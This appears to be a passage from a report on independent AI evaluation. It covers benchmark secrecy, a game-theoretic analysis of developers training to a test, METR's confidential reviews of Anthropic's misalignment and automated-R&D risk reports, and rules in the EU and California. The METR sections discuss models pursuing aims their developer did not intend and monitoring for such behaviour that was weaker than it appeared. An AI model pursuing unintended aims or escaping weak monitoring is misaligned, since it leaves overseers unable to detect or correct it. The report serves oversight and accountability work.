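The SAT's publisher hides the questions but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST similarly keeps the images in its face-recognition tests secret but publishes its methods and results. The data company Scale AI also keeps the questions for its SEAL rankings private, but it says little about their design. Stanford publishes everything in its HELM benchmark, including the prompts, so anyone can check the tests, but developers can also train on them.

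Truong and colleagues rate organisational trust in NIST and HELM as high and in Scale as moderate. These ratings are their own judgements rather than survey results, and most of the researchers work at Stanford, which produces HELM. The distinction between content and design is still useful for FrontierMath, because announcing in November 2024 who owned the problems and who had the solutions would not have revealed any answers.

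### Choosing the tasks at random

A developer can adapt to a hidden test without learning its questions. If Heron's developer knows that a test covers only mathematics and coding, it has a reason to train for those and neglect other abilities. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer builds a model to score well, and then the evaluator runs the test.

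If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that list, because it gets no reward for any other ability, however important. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a secret list, the developer has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, with most effort going to the most likely ones. These may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer doesn't know what the evaluator has missed. An evaluator can therefore get a better model by hiding the limits of its knowledge.

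The benefit of drawing test questions at random depends on what the developer expects the test to cover. If the developer thinks each task's chance of appearing is proportional to its importance to society, the best model for the test is also the best for society. But if it correctly guesses that the evaluator always tests mathematics, drawing the questions at random achieves little.

Repeated tests give the developer a better idea of what to expect. Suppose there are N possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds. For a developer whose initial beliefs match the tasks' importance, the paper proves that the loss to society is at most

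4B × kt/(kt + N)

Here B is the largest difference that two models can show on any one task. With 400 possible tasks, revealing 10 limits the loss to about 10% of B, and revealing 40 limits it to about 36%. After 133 the limit reaches 100%, and since the loss can't exceed B anyway, the formula provides no guarantee from then on. The actual loss may be smaller than these limits.

Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score less precise. Truong and colleagues offer a formula for the best compromise, but it adds the variance of the score to the limit on the loss, weighting the two equally. If the evaluator has 400 pass-or-fail tasks, the model passes about half, and the evaluator replaces a tenth of the mix each round, the formula gives about three tasks per round. A score from three such tasks has a standard error of 29 points, so it would be useless for choosing between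 models.

Their other, more practical remedy is for the evaluator to keep looking for abilities it has neglected, for example by studying users' complaints, and to change the mix of tasks accordingly. In a simulation built from MMLU-Pro questions, the evaluator began with tasks covering four of eight skills. The loss kept growing when the mix stayed the same, but rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected the mix.

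New questions of the same kinds would not have this effect, because the developer would still know which skills to train. This supports South Korea's plan for a "moving target", provided that the ministry changes what it tests and not just the questions. Changing what it tests may be slow. HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers produced hundreds a year.

The analysis has not been tried on real developers, whose beliefs are hard to measure. It also assumes developers want high scores, which may not be true when a test measures a dangerous ability such as hacking.

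### What confidential access adds

Some claims are about more than a score, and checking them requires a developer's internal records. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its July models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report.

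The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The confidential material included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These made the reviewers think that Anthropic's systems for monitoring its models for bad behaviour were weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have reached the same verdict on the July models, but for a worse reason. The reason matters for later models because, if the risk is low only because the models' ability is limited, it will rise as they improve unless better monitoring or alignment makes up for it.

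Other people can't inspect those examples, so they have to rely on METR's judgement. It helps that the finding was unwelcome to Anthropic, which had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The unused veto is reassuring about this review but less so about reviews in general, because the public might never hear of one that a company had blocked.

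METR's earlier reviews worked similarly. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could judge what the public would miss. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it listed its public and non-public evidence separately. The non-public evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to METR's questions. Such a list lets readers see how much of a conclusion they could check themselves.

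Reviewers given access have not always reached favourable conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a February 2026 claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. In a progress report for its donors, METR (2026) wrote that broader analysis and deeper access in another project had allowed it to put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before. METR wants to impress its donors, but the claim is plausible because many of a reviewer's caveats concern things it was not allowed to see.

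### Redaction and access that a company can withdraw

Anthropic expanded METR's access in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

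Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the company as saying it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

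METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much deeper investigation that followed three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had described in October. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

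The lighter review in October was therefore published in full, while the deeper one in November was published with most of its best evidence redacted. Deeper access makes a reviewer's conclusion better informed but can also make it harder for others to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who could see it might have reached a different conclusion.

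On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but added that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this second judgment even though it depends on Anthropic for access and so had reason to keep quiet.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

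Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic published the terms. The lack of a veto answers part of the objection, and METR's critical findings are evidence that its social ties have not silenced it. But the point about authority still holds, because METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and can stay without the bank's consent. It would help to publish the reason if the arrangement ends early, and to give a second evaluator the same access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

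Access to a model doesn't guarantee a good test. Evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation work.

### How common outside evidence is

Deep reviews of this kind are rare. Türkoğlu sampled 40 technical reports on openly downloadable models, and eight included any third-party evaluation. Because the sample is small, the share among similar reports could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

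The standard for inclusion was low. The Mistral 7B report qualified because it mentioned that "independent human evaluation was conducted". Two language models coded the 40 reports, and a third decided the cases where their codes differed. A program checked that their quotations were real, but no person had yet checked the models' interpretation of them.

Outsiders may have tested a model even if the company's report includes no outside evidence. Companies write these reports for the release, often before outsiders can get the model, and anyone can test an open model afterwards. The figure of 8 in 40 describes what a reader is likely to find on the day of the announcement, when most of the news coverage appears.

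*Evaluation Cards*, a project that gathers published results on thousands of models, found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. That party was often not the developer. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. Outside parties and developers have both published a fair number of scores, but rarely for the same model on the same benchmark.

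When several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold doesn't account for chance or the number of questions in a benchmark, so some of those differences mean little. Outsiders described their tests more fully than developers did, but still poorly. In the 180 pairs reported by both, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and developers had filled in none.

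The project takes its data from public leaderboards and volunteers. It includes too many English-language benchmarks and leading models to represent all AI testing, and it may well overstate how much outside testing obscure models get.

### Standards and laws in late 2026

Developers can choose arrangements that favour them partly because few rules prevent it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can cite the standard when a company proposes a veto or a secret contract, but the company can refuse its terms.

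*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors would examine non-public information about the company as well as its models. No one is required to follow the proposal, and the profession it depends on barely exists.

Anthropic also reports signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The value of such a pledge depends on terms like those in the table at the start of this section, especially who decides what to publish.

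Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, such as helping with weapons or large cyberattacks. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. It must then justify the omission to the EU's AI Office.

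Signatories to the code also agree to give independent evaluators free access to models on the market and, to prevent leakage, not to train on the evaluators' questions or the models' answers without permission. The promise not to train is in writing, unlike the one about FrontierMath, but outsiders would still find it hard to check.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which include evaluating models with systemic risk. The Act's obligations for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining their providers.

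California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They don't have to involve any, so a developer could comply by truthfully stating that it used none. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

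Both the code and the California law are about severe risks. Neither would require Heron's developer to have an outsider check its 80% result in science before using it to sell the model. The kind of consumer-protection law the FTC applied to Workado is more relevant to that problem.

None of these rules requires a developer to predict the score an outside tester will get. The EU code comes closest. It requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They must explain their assumptions and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Because this forecast is about future models, a company could get it right and still misjudge its current model's score on a new test by ten points or more.
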